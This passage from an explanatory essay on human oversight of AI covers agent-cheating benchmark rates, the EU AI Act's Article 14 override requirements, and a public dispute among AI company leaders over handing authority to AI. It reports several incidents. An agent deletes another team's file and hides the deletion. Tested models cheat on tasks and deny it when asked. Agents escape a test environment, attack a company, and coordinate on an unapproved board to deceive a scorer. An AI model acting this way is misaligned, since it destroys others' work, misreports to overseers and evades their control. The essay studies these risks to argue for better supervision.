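| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A supervisor who saw only the result would have found more free space, as requested.

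The differences between models mean that capable AI doesn't have to cheat. But even a low rate matters when agents do a lot of work. At 0.8%, an agent would cheat eight times in 1,000 tasks like these. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan chose the scenarios to reveal cheating, so the rates don't apply directly to everyday work. It pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

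Asking the agent whether it cheated may not help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

An incident in July 2026 suggests that using more agents does not necessarily provide an independent check. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

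The strongest objection to treating AI advice like a correct interlock is that an AI agent's goal may differ from the user's. The emergency cooling at Three Mile Island served the same goal as the crew, who were mistaken about how to reach it. When an agent has a different goal from the user, the supervisor may be the only one in the process trying to do what the user wanted.

### Laws that require a power to override

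The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and some medical devices. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
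- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

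Article 14 addresses both errors by requiring a power to override and warning against over-reliance. But a company can provide a stop button and a trained supervisor without finding out whether the supervisor's overrides make decisions better or worse. The backup driver in Tempe also had the power to take control at any time.

US courts have relied on human discretion in a similar way. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes rulings by the supreme courts of Indiana (2010) and Wisconsin (2016) on risk scores in criminal sentencing. Both courts accepted the scores on the understanding that judges would decide how much weight to give them. Most judges in the bail study used their discretion badly, which gives some reason to doubt this safeguard. But sentencing is a different decision from bail, and the courts were also protecting a defendant's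 right to individual treatment, which an accuracy figure does not measure.

### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

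Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that not everyone who expected one thought it was good.

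Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but said that giving it more freedom in particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives" (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

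Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, agreed with that criticism. These companies compete, and each has a commercial interest in how the public sees its position.

Wang and Altman objected to handing over society or the future, which Amodei also says he opposes, so the two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. The harder cases lie between driving a car and governing. An AI that decides which patients get the last intensive-care beds is doing a job, but it is also applying a view about whose life should come first. Accident records can help with the medical prediction in that decision, but not with the choice of values.

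### Which lessons carry over

The record offers useful advice for supervising AI, but most of it comes with conditions.

Bad Aibling and Vanderbilt are strong reasons for equipment to show why it is blocking an action. An AI that refuses a request or recommends an unexpected treatment should likewise point to its evidence. This helps only if the supervisor can check that evidence independently, for example against a laboratory result, because the AI's own explanation may be wrong or misleading.

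The enforced pause that German investigators proposed for stopped trains could work when a supervisor overrides AI, if the supervisor can learn something during the pause. It can also protect against over-reliance if it applies before someone approves an action that is hard to undo. It would not help when there is no time to wait, such as when a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

A second opinion on an AI's advice should come from a person who has not yet seen the AI's answer, or from a model with different weaknesses.

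Organisations that use AI could review a sample of overrides, as hospitals do, to find good advice that supervisors rejected. They would also need to check a sample of accepted advice, because reviewing only overrides would miss bad advice that supervisors let through.

The case for removing people's ability to override an AI is strongest when the AI has one narrow task with a known goal, testers have counted both its wrong actions and its successes in real use, people can't respond in time, and a wrong action would do little harm or be easy to reverse. The F-16's automatic pull-up system fits much of this description, though pilots can still override it.

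An agent with access to a company's files and bank accounts meets few of these conditions. Its users may still tire of approving hundreds of harmless requests and switch the approvals off, much as the staff at Mottarone clamped the brake open after weeks of false stops. But the next request could be harmful. The company could instead let the agent do reversible work without asking and require approval only for steps such as payments and permanent deletions, so that the approver has time to read each request.
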